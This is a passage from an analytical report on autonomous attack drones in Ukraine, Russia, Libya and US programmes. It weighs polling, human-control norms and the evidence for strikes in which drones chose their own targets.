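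Although this system was rated lowest, only Britain's average fell below 4, the middle of the scale (the paper misprints the midpoint as 3.5). The averages were 3.89 in Britain, 4.15 in Germany, 4.42 in France and 4.65 in Italy. Yet in the same survey, average agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control was 6.13 in Britain and 6.17 in Germany. Many people evidently endorse the rule but tolerate a system that breaks it. The word "defence" may have raised the ratings, and between a quarter and a third of respondents in these four countries gave the system no rating. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or Turkey.

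Earlier polling appeared to show more opposition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reported that 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned that poll, and its question included no military reason to support their use.

Poll results depend on wording in the United States too. *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 73% supported requiring an operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill. Even so, 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to make that decision alone. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, offered a middle option. It found that 49%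 wanted research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment, while 21% wanted to develop and deploy them. In an older American survey described by Good Authority, serving personnel and veterans opposed autonomous weapons more than the general public did.

Public support for autonomous weapons rises when a rival has them. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that this changed to 53% in favour and 32% opposed when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first. The share strongly in favour roughly doubled, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, found the same effect in an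 experiment with 2,500 Americans, and support also rose when participants learned that allies were developing the weapons. But the news did not change how many people wanted global limits, so the public may want its own army to keep up and still favour a treaty. An enemy already killing people with such drones would presumably raise support more, but both studies concern development and neither tested this.

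Public support for autonomous drones may depend more on their accuracy than on who the enemy is. *Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 American adults to judge a strike on a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. With no information about errors, only 7% preferred an autonomous drone to a remotely piloted one. Telling people that both carried the same risk of hitting civilians by mistake roughly doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone. Telling them that its risk was slightly lower raised those odds another tenfold, which implies support of around 60%. Naming officers who would be accountable made no significant difference. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, found similar reactions to risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect.

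These experiments measure how people react to an assumption the researchers supply. The political scientist Charli Carpenter made that objection in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), after Horowitz ran an experiment that asked people to suppose that autonomous weapons worked better and protected American troops. Nobody fighting near a village has that assurance. But if armies could show that their drones made fewer mistakes than pilots, much of the public resistance would probably disappear, even among people who now say a machine should never decide.

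### Setting limits before launch

Some advocates of autonomy would move human control earlier. In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey proposes that commanders decide in advance what a drone may attack, where and for how long. Testers would certify each system for particular kinds of target. Staff would divide the map into cells and set a ceiling on autonomy in each, according to the risk to civilians and friendly troops. The drone would carry this map from launch and change mode at cell boundaries, without needing a radio link. When the permitted time ran out, it would fall back to its most restrictive mode. Its navigation drifts without satellites, so it could not act alone in a cell that required precision if its position was uncertain.

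Such limits can cut errors sharply. With the 1% false alarm rate used earlier, a drone that passes five civilian vehicles in ten minutes has about a 5% chance of flagging at least one. If it stays up all afternoon and passes 200, the chance is 87%. The software is the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from the commander's choice of area and time.

Carey argues that this is real control, starting with how poor the alternative can be. An operator who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds is, in Carey's phrase, "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". A commander drawing a map has time to consult intelligence and ask who lives there. The decision is also recorded with a name and an expiry time, so an investigator can ask whether the cell was really empty. Navies already work this way. The captain of a warship with the Aegis air defence system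 selects rules for expected threats rather than approving every interception. Armies have long used kill boxes, areas in which crews may attack for a set time with fewer clearances.

But aircrews in a kill box still look at what they are about to hit. Under Carey's scheme, a person judges a place and a type of object, and nobody judges the particular target. The drone remains at level 5 inside the cell, which is compatible with the US standard of "appropriate" judgment but not with the human-control norm. If the map counts as human control, governments could claim to have kept the norm while giving up the part that protects individuals. Carey also cites declared minefields as a precedent, which is awkward because mines explode regardless of who sets them off.

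How much this matters depends on the type of target. When a drone spends 20 minutes searching for tanks on ground that reconnaissance has just checked, a commander can know fairly well what it will encounter, and limits set in advance achieve much of what approving each strike would. These limits fail when the targets are people on foot, because the commander cannot know before launch which soldiers will be wounded or surrender afterward. Limits also become harder to set as autonomy moves into ground operations and cities, a shift that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes.

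Commanders under pressure would have reason to draw the cells too large and renew them without looking again. Carey expects AI eventually to classify the ground better than people can, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as a person makes the final designation. A commander who signs dozens of these cells in a morning would be much like the hurried operator, except that each signature would cover every drone that flies in that cell.

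## How far Ukraine and Russia have gone

By late 2026 both armies in Ukraine were flying level 2 drones every day, and each had apparently tested drones that choose their own targets. The tests are much harder to document than the daily flights. The press didn't report one Ukrainian test for two years, and outsiders know about the Russian ones mainly from wreckage that Ukraine collected and interpreted.

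### From pilots to terminal guidance

In the first months after the 2022 invasion, Ukrainian soldiers used shop-bought drones for reconnaissance and support, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025). FPV drones followed, and a pilot flew each one to impact. Guidance software came late, and few drones had it. CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

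Some operations from this period sound more autonomous than they were. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People steered all of them remotely, so the attack was at level 1. CSIS notes that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, which makes official announcements hard to interpret.

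During 2025, terminal guidance spread across Ukrainian FPV drones and moved many of them from level 1 to level 2. Russia took the same step. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that a Russian operator still chooses the target and the drone then pursues it. The institute had described both armies' drones in much the same way in June 2025.

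Level 3 is rarer. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian crews have flown more than a hundred missions with Swarmer's software for coordinating groups of drones. The software works out which drone strikes first, but a person authorises the attack. Both armies also fly interceptors that lock on to a target and chase it. In January 2026 Ukraine and the American company Palantir launched the Brave1 Dataroom, which lets developers train and test interceptor software on battlefield data. Ukraine's Arms Monitor expected the project to lead to the framework for a nationwide system of autonomous interceptors by mid-summer. Such a system could run at level 4, though mostly against uncrewed aircraft.

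At least 200 Ukrainian companies work on military AI, and the army's battle management system, Delta, gives developers a large store of data for training models. Russia has said little about its programme since 2022. Euromaidan Press traces the programme to military research centres, subsidiaries of the state arms group Rostec and a university in southern Russia. Stepanenko says Russia has no equivalent of Delta yet. Russia's advantage is centralised production, which lets it copy a successful design in large numbers, as it did with fibre-optic drones.

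More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that no drone yet navigates, searches, selects and strikes without a person. But one of them, a mathematician who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had this capability and seldom used it. Another, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces, said AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see in battlefield tests. Both remarks would make sense if the technology exists but crews don't trust it.

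### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) disclosed a test from two years earlier. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

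By Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Once there, the drones switched into what he called "Terminator Mode" and searched a set area for anything to attack. They had no radio link and sent back no video, so nobody could watch them, approve a target or call off a strike. Afterwards a crew flew piloted drones over the area to see what had happened and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

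This was level 5, and the targets included people. Nobody recorded the strikes, and SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that investigators attributed the deaths to the drones afterwards. That inference depends on how well they knew what the area looked like just before the launch. Around Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, a shell or an ordinary FPV drone could easily have killed the two men and wrecked the truck. Pictures of the truck intact an hour earlier or drone fragments beside the bodies would largely settle the question, but the published accounts mention neither.

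Kokhanovskyy's own figures don't support his claim that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If no two drones hit the same target, at most three of the ten succeeded, and one drone could have caused all the damage if the soldiers were standing beside the truck. No one counted what the drones missed. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how the drones compared with pilots at finding and hitting targets.

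Kokhanovskyy's account is fairly good evidence that somebody launched drones set to attack whatever they found. He had direct knowledge of his company's product, and the story was awkward for the government whose embassy had invited him. His account is weaker evidence that the drones killed anyone. It can't show whether the attack was lawful, because a soldier trying to surrender to a drone with no video link would have left no trace. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

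According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said only that his company has not repeated the test, though many reports call it a one-off. He could not speak for every other manufacturer and brigade. He also has conflicting motives. He sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, so he gains if people believe the test worked, but calling it a single trial limits the embarrassment to his customers. The first test took two years to become public, so a second one in 2025 might not be public yet.

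Nobody ordered more of the weapons after the test, which gives his statement some indirect support. An army as short of crews as Ukraine's would have ordered a weapon that really killed everything in its area. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded similarly that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. But a ban on such weapons could equally explain the lack of orders. Ukraine experimented at level 5 again after the test. By July 2026 a former defence minister was describing strikes in Crimea by drones that chose their own targets.

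### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's most famous drone attack is harder to classify. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, some thousands of kilometres from the front, and struck long-range bombers on the ground. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. The SBU later said it had combined piloting with AI. When some drones lost their signal, software took over and flew them along a planned route, and the warhead went off automatically when a drone reached its designated target.

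A drone whose pilot flew it into a bomber was at level 1. One that lost its link after somebody had assigned it a particular aircraft was at level 2. If any drone lost its link before being assigned an aircraft and then looked for something shaped like a bomber, it would have been at level 5 for a few seconds. However, the SBU's reference to a designated target suggests that planners had assigned the aircraft beforehand.

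Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that after the attack the Russians put tyres and fresh paint on their aircraft to confuse image recognition. This shows that the Russian air force feared image recognition, but not how the Ukrainian drones had found their targets. Even under the interpretation that gives the drones the most autonomy, they attacked objects that are military by nature, inside a military base that people had chosen. Spiderweb is therefore much more like the old exception for Harpy than the search near Chasiv Yar.

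### The V2U and the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

Russia's nearest counterpart is the V2U, a small winged attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) said in June 2025 that it could search for and choose targets by itself. HUR reported that it carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and probably navigated by comparing its camera view with stored images of the ground. A few weeks earlier, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov had warned of Russian drones that identify and strike targets without an operator and don't distinguish military from civilian targets. AI Frontiers, which reports the warning, does not name the model, but the description fits the V2U.

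Neither HUR nor Beskrestnov saw the instructions the V2U was given. A computer that can recognise a lorry can also follow one that an operator has marked, or simply keep the drone on course. In August 2026 HUR found the same Nvidia module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Cruise missiles were already navigating to fixed targets by matching pictures of terrain decades ago. The module therefore shows only that level 5 was possible. There is no public count of how many V2Us Russia has launched, or of which modes they were launched in.

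The evidence is better for another Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 one flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Seven weeks later the New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises those findings. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas had cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas. Their software was unencrypted, and investigators found in it terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks.

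Each of these findings answers a different question.

| Finding | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Nobody could watch or stop the drone by radio | Whether a person had fixed the exact target before launch |
| Camera and small computer | The drone could process images on board | Whether it used them to navigate, aim or search |
| Stored terrain images | It could follow a route without satellites | How it chose a target |
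| Code for types of object | Developers had trained it to recognise them | Whether the search was switched on, and over how large an area |

The missing antenna is the most useful clue, because it rules out levels 3 and 4. (A fibre-optic drone needs no antenna either, but it carries a spool that investigators would recognise.) That leaves levels 2 and 5. Investigators believe that an operator programmed each drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the software was supposed to find a propane tank and steer into it. If the software could attack only the tanks at that station, a person had chosen the target and the software selected only the point of impact, which is level 2. If it would have attacked any propane tank the drone passed, including one behind a house, the drone was at level 5. The mission file would show how far the drone was allowed to search, but the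 published accounts don't describe one.

The evidence linking the wreckage to the deaths is also indirect. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the data came from drones that had failed to explode. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two such wrecks, but Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. The conclusion that it was the same type rests on which drones it flew with and on what Ukrainian investigators say. That is probably enough to support the conclusion, since Ukraine had found similar wrecks before July and says Russia had been testing these drones over the city since May.

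Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone "determined targets on its own". Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS makes a more careful claim in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), calling it the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. The three people who died were near a building that the drone flew into on its way to something else. Neither a person nor the software had selected them, and a clumsy pilot could have killed them in the same way. The person who sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city remains responsible for where it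 went.

Evidence from wreckage probably also exaggerates how autonomous Russia's drones are compared with Ukraine's. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones to stop Russia from copying it. A Russian investigator with an intact Ukrainian drone would therefore learn much less than the Ukrainians learned in Zaporizhzhia.

### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

Reports agree that Ukraine requires a person to make the final decision, but they differ on what the rule covers. Tom's Hardware describes it as a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people. Small Wars Journal says Ukraine prohibits "the use of AI during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance Ukrainian crews use every day. Neither article quotes an order or gives a date, and no Ministry of Defence text of the rule appears to be public. The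 rule most likely means that a person must choose or approve the target, which would allow levels 1 to 3.

It may also be quite new. In a spring 2025 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, Bondar said Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a non-binding white paper from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. By her account, the paper set out Ukraine's aim not to limit military AI and its wish to comply with international law. CSIS says Ukraine also has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon system. If Bondar was right and no secret order existed, the test near Chasiv Yar broke no specific Ukrainian rule, although the general laws of war still applied.

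Ordinary practice seems to fit the rule. InternetUA reports that, after news of the test, a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions. Ukraine's Arms Monitor finds that people also make the key decisions for armed robots, which soldiers consider essential because the machines may misidentify targets or attack civilians. One soldier told AI Frontiers that a person must take part in every process. But human choice does not guarantee restraint. AI Frontiers also reports that Ukraine changed its drone training so that crews treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats, and a National Guard soldier said he had seen guidance software lock on to a target whether or not it was a civilian vehicle.

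In their public statements, officials have been moving away from the rule. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office and a former head of HUR, told the Kyiv Security Forum on 23 April 2026 that Ukraine had already developed drones "capable of independently identifying targets and maneuvering" and needed to produce more of them, according to the Office of the President of Ukraine's *Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). *Head of Zelenskyy's Office reveals Ukraine is preparing technological "presents" for Russians* (Mazurenko, 2026) quotes him calling for "a transition to autonomous systems" with these abilities, which would soon "make a nice present for the enemy".

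Neither account quotes Budanov as saying that the drones need no real-time control. Their ability to identify targets independently does not imply it, since drones at level 3 can also do this. In the official account he also asked for new ways of transmitting control signals, which suggests that he expected crews to keep sending them. A few weeks later he was still speaking of prototypes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Smart autonomous drones will define future*.

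At the end of July 2026, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said the drone had been tested in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but not mass-produced. Zelensky had dismissed Fedorov that summer after six months in office. According to Meduza, no reports of deaths from the strikes had appeared by late August.

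Fedorov is a better source than Kokhanovskyy for the claim that Ukraine has used level 5 drones in combat, because he ran the ministry that would have known. He was not neutral, since he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. He also gave no numbers and did not describe the targets. The tests may have stayed within the old exception for military equipment if the drones attacked radars or parked aircraft, but they went well beyond it if the drones hunted lorries.

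The commander's insistence that people decide, and Kyiv's silence about Chasiv Yar, suggest that officials still feel some pressure to respect the human-control norm, though Fedorov apparently felt much less. He offered no excuse for the tests and presented autonomous attack as the next stage of the war. According to Tom's Hardware, other officials said at the June press event that the government was discussing with manufacturers how to loosen the rule. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

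### Why a strike video doesn't show who chose

In April 2026 Ukraine's Azov corps published footage of its campaign against Russian supply lines, and Modern Ghana describes a video in which a Hornet drone dives at a Russian lorry. The video would look much the same whether a pilot flew the drone all the way, a pilot marked the lorry and handed over control, or the software found the lorry and a person approved the strike. A very steady dive suggests that software was steering, but it doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the lorry half a minute earlier. The presence or absence of boxes round vehicles doesn't show this either, since a level 1 pilot may have them on the screen and an editor can remove them.

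People attacked by a drone also can't tell whether a human is controlling it. A Russian military blogger wrote that the Hornet "identifies its target and attacks", which fairly describes what the men on the road see, whether or not an operator is watching through the camera.

Published footage also leaves out level 5 almost by definition, because a drone with no link sends no video. The attacks that matter most for the norm would have to come to light through a second drone, a wreck or a witness. Small Wars Journal points out that investigators may also find no operator logs for weapons without a data link. Reliable evidence would have to come from the system's internal records. The drone could log when it detected, selected and attacked something, and investigators could compare that log with the crew's orders and the times of any approvals. Only the armed forces hold such records, if anyone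 keeps them at all.

### How many strikes use autonomy

The table places the main systems on the levels of delegation. Where two levels appear, the evidence does not settle which is right.

| Date | System | Level | Known scale | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Piloted drones | 1 | Most of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built in 2024 | CSIS |
| From 2024 | Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | 2 | 10,000 ordered in 2024, common by 2026 | CSIS for the order |
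| Mid-2024 | Aero Center quadcopters | 5 | Ten drones, one test | New Scientist |
| June 2025 | Operation Spiderweb | 1 and 2, perhaps briefly 5 | 117 drones | Zelensky and the SBU |
| From 2025 | Russian V2U | 2 or 5 | Unknown | HUR |
| By 2026 | Groups using Swarmer software | 3 | Over 100 missions | Euromaidan Press |
| By 2026 | Interceptors that lock on and pursue | 2 | In use by both armies | Euromaidan Press |
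| By July 2026 | Ukrainian drone tested in Crimea | 5 | Several strikes, not mass-produced | Kramer |
| From May 2026 | Russian Molniya with Nvidia module | 2 or 5 | Repeated waves over one city | Meduza |

Neither army publishes the share of its strikes that use any autonomy. The 10,000 drones of 2024 give a starting point for Ukraine, but a share of drones is not a share of hits. Guided drones hit more often, so they account for more of the successful strikes than their numbers suggest. If a share g of drones has guidance, and guided and piloted drones hit at rates h1 and h0, the guided share of all hits is

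g·h1 / (g·h1 + (1 − g)·h0).

The table below uses a 75% hit rate for guided drones. It compares that rate first with the 15% that CSIS's figures suggest for piloted drones, then with the 43% that Jajcay's team achieved.

| Drones with guidance | Share of hits if pilots hit 15% | Share of hits if pilots hit 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Ukraine's 2024 order) | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 36% | 16% |
| 30% | 68% | 43% |
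| 50% | 83% | 64% |

In 2024, software probably steered the final approach in no more than one or two of every hundred Ukrainian hits. By late 2026, the share may well be between a third and two-thirds. This guess assumes that between a tenth and a half of Ukrainian FPV drones now carry guidance software. Production figures do little to narrow the range. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* cites an American defence official's estimate that Ukraine will build 6 to 7 million FPV drones in 2026, but gives no breakdown by software. Russia's share is probably lower, at least in sectors where its crews rely on fibre-optic drones and steer them all the way to the target.

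It is easier to put an upper limit on the share at levels 4 and 5, because the total number of hits is so large. Ukraine's drone forces hit 180,000 targets in May 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. For level 5 to make up 1% of that, Ukraine would have needed 1,800 such hits, or nearly 60 a day. Crews, manufacturers and Russian wreck collectors would have noticed that many, and Fedorov said two months later that his drone was not in mass production. Leaving out interceptors, the Ukrainian share is very probably below 1% and may be below 0.1%.

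The Russian figure is more uncertain because Russia publishes no comparable total. The Molniyas came over Zaporizhzhia in repeated waves, and if each one really searched for its own target, a few dozen a day could make up 1% of a Russian total as large as Ukraine's.

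## How drone autonomy reaches other armed forces

Few armies have Ukraine's experience with guided drones, but many can now buy or build them. Bode and Watts (2023) counted nearly 24 states that produced loitering munitions by mid-2022, up from fewer than 10 in 2017. Of the 24 models they examined, 14 could attack people and 18 were advertised for use in populated areas. Most manufacturers say that an operator watches the weapon over a two-way link and authorises the attack. Buyers don't have to follow this practice, so the weapons can spread well before it does.

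### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most disputed export is the Kargu-2, a small rotary-wing loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. Turkey supplied it to the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, which was fighting the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020, and Haftar's units were soon retreating.

In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", a group in which it included the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. The panel added that operators had programmed these systems to attack without needing a data link, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

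The "or" in that wording means that any particular attack could have come from a remotely piloted drone. A level 2 drone can also attack without a link once its operator has marked a target. Only "find" clearly points to level 5, and the panel offered no evidence for it. Its account of the offensive gives no date, place or number of dead for any Kargu-2 attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first to report on the passage, also hedged, writing "if anyone was killed" (WRVO, 2021).

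STM replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, spoke of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to EurAsian Times. The Turkish official İsmail Demir also denied the allegation, in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Turkish military sources confirmed in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2s several times, but said the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. If so, the drones were operating at level 2 or 3.

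These denials are less convincing because STM had previously advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". A manufacturer has reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down after a UN investigation, so neither statement is strong evidence by itself.

The panel was in a poor position to settle the matter. War and the pandemic kept its members from travelling, so they worked mostly from testimony and social media, according to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. The French article adds that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, nobody could be expected to establish that they were fully autonomous. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN research institute UNIDIR, says that the drones could probably pick out moving objects on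 video, but that even inspecting one might not show exactly what it could do.

Tripoli's forces very probably used Kargu-2s against Haftar's troops, since even Turkish sources accept that they did. A drone may have chosen its own target, but this is unproven.

The panel found that Turkey had broken the UN arms embargo by delivering the Kargu-2. Once the drone had arrived, the only known limit on its use was the operators' own practice. The panel also listed an Israeli Harpy, a weapon built to choose its own radar targets, among the illegal deliveries to Tripoli's side, but could not say who had sent it.

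OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) summarises a Turkish news report from that June on STM's continuing exports of the Kargu and its military use. A month later, STM (2025) released footage of six Kargus flying in formation towards a mock vehicle and a mock group of soldiers. The swarm divided itself, with three drones diving at the soldiers and three at the vehicle. STM says the software matches each type of drone to a type of target, and that each drone can make decisions without a central command. The company mentions "designated targets" but does not say who designated them or whether anyone had to approve the attack. The footage shows what STM wants to sell, and customers may still have a person control each attack.

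### Parts, software and copies

States that can't buy a finished weapon can often buy the parts. In October 2020, soon after Azerbaijan went to war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, Canada suspended exports to Turkey of cameras for the Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted armed drone. It cancelled the permits in April 2021, partly because of evidence that Azerbaijan's side had used Canadian parts in the war, according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*. Canada restricted where the cameras went rather than who chose the targets. Even restrictions on destination can easily fail. American export controls already covered Russia when Ukraine began finding Nvidia computers in the wreckage of Russian drones.

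Software is even harder to contain. Drones in Operation Spiderweb ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot that began as a hobby project. A code of conduct bars ArduPilot's developers from helping to turn it into a weapon, but its open-source licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. ArduPilot handles flight and navigation, so it doesn't by itself shift the choice of target from a person to the drone.

Foreign companies also take what they learn in Ukraine to other customers. Auterion, an American software company, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The month before, it had signed an agreement with Taiwan's state weapons developer. The kits mainly provide terminal guidance, so this route has spread level 2 autonomy. Ukraine's rule on the final decision binds Ukrainian troops but does not apply in Taiwan.

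Captured weapons come with no conditions. On 25 October 2026 Iran's army said it had shot down an American LUCAS attack drone over Bandar Abbas. DeCamp (2026), in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*, reports that Iranian state television published a photograph of the wreckage and said Iran had downed another in July. The United States had not confirmed either loss. A wreck can reveal a drone's components and perhaps its software, but not the American orders on when to use it.

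Iran would learn little from the basic design of LUCAS, which is a copy of its own Shahed-136. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reports that the Arizona company SpektreWorks first built a target drone that imitated the Shahed for air defence training, then turned it into a weapon. An Iranian military spokesman called the copying an honour, NextGen Defense reports. This kind of copying passes on a drone's design and price, but the country that copies it has to decide for itself how many decisions to delegate to the drone.

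### What other states have bought and used

The last column of the table gives the highest level for which there is reasonable public evidence. Advertised modes do not count.

| State | Bought or built | Seen in combat | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Harpy, Harop and other loitering munitions | Explosive drones launched inside Iran, June 2025 | 5 against radars, by design |
| Turkey | Kargu, Bayraktar TB2 | Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | 2 or 3, with 5 alleged |
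| Iran | Shahed-136 | Attacks on Israel, and Russian use in Ukraine | 2 |
| China | Armed drones for export, swarm prototypes | Exported drones in Libya | 1 or 2 |
| India | Israeli loitering munitions | Strikes on Pakistan, May 2025 | 2 or 3 |
| Azerbaijan | Turkish and Israeli drones | Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | 1 to 3 |
| Taiwan | American Altius drones | None | No combat evidence |
| European states | Guided attack drones, including Germany's HX-2 | Use by Ukrainian crews | 2 |

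Israel is the clearest case of a state with an established level 5 weapon, the Harpy, though it hunts radars. Its better-known successor, the Harop, has an operator who approves the attack. Azerbaijan used Harops in 2020. In May 2025 Pakistan's army said it had shot down 25 Harops launched by India, and India said its targets were air defence radars. Neither country published anything showing whether a person or the weapon had picked out each radar.

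The Shahed shows that a weapon can succeed with little autonomy. Someone enters the target's location before launch and the drone flies there. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, drones are much more lethal if each has satellite navigation and a preprogrammed target, even if they can't communicate with one another. Large numbers of Shaheds can overwhelm air defences even though they are only at level 2.

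China's own forces have not tested their swarms in a war, so its exports are better evidence. The UN panel recorded that the United Arab Emirates moved at least nine Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones from Libya to a base in Egypt. It also reproduced a Libyan technical report on a drone strike that killed about 30 cadets at Tripoli's military academy in January 2020. Military engineers identified fragments of a laser-guided Chinese missile. Such a missile usually follows a laser spot that a crew member keeps on the target, so a person almost certainly chose the academy.

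Taiwan and most European states have bought more autonomous drones than they have used. In 2024, American officials approved the sale of up to 291 Altius drones to Taiwan, and deliveries began in August 2025. These drones can run at level 3 or 4. The German company Helsing, which announced an order of 6,000 HX-2 drones for Ukraine in February 2025, says a person stays "in or on the loop", which covers both level 3 and level 4.

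### The American build-up

The United States is buying cheap attack drones at a speed unusual for the Pentagon. Its forces first used the LUCAS drone in combat on 28 February 2026, during the opening strikes of the war with Iran. Simkins gives its price as about $35,000. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command spoke of "countless" one-way attack drones, but the command declined to answer detailed questions from Aerospace America. Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer, told the magazine it was too early to judge how effective LUCAS had been.

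Simkins calls the LUCAS drone autonomous, and DefenseScoop lists autonomy and swarming among its features. Lorin Selby, a retired admiral, told Aerospace America that some of the drones carry satellite terminals so that crews can redirect them in flight with "humans in the loop". He suggested radars and fuel depots as targets, which planners can often choose before launch. The public record therefore supports level 2, perhaps with some level 3, and contains no case of a LUCAS finding its own target.

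The Pentagon was planning mass production by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). In July American forces attacked Iran again with one-way aerial drones and, for the first time, one-way sea drones (Egypt Independent, *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes*, 2026). In November the manufacturer Machina won a $9 million contract to show that it could build LUCAS in portable factories at remote sites (Altman, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, 2026).

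U.S. Army plans could increase how much is delegated to drones. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes a vision of launching these drones at warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. A warship can travel far while a slow drone is in the air, so either someone has to keep sending the drone the ship's new position or the drone has to search for the ship itself.

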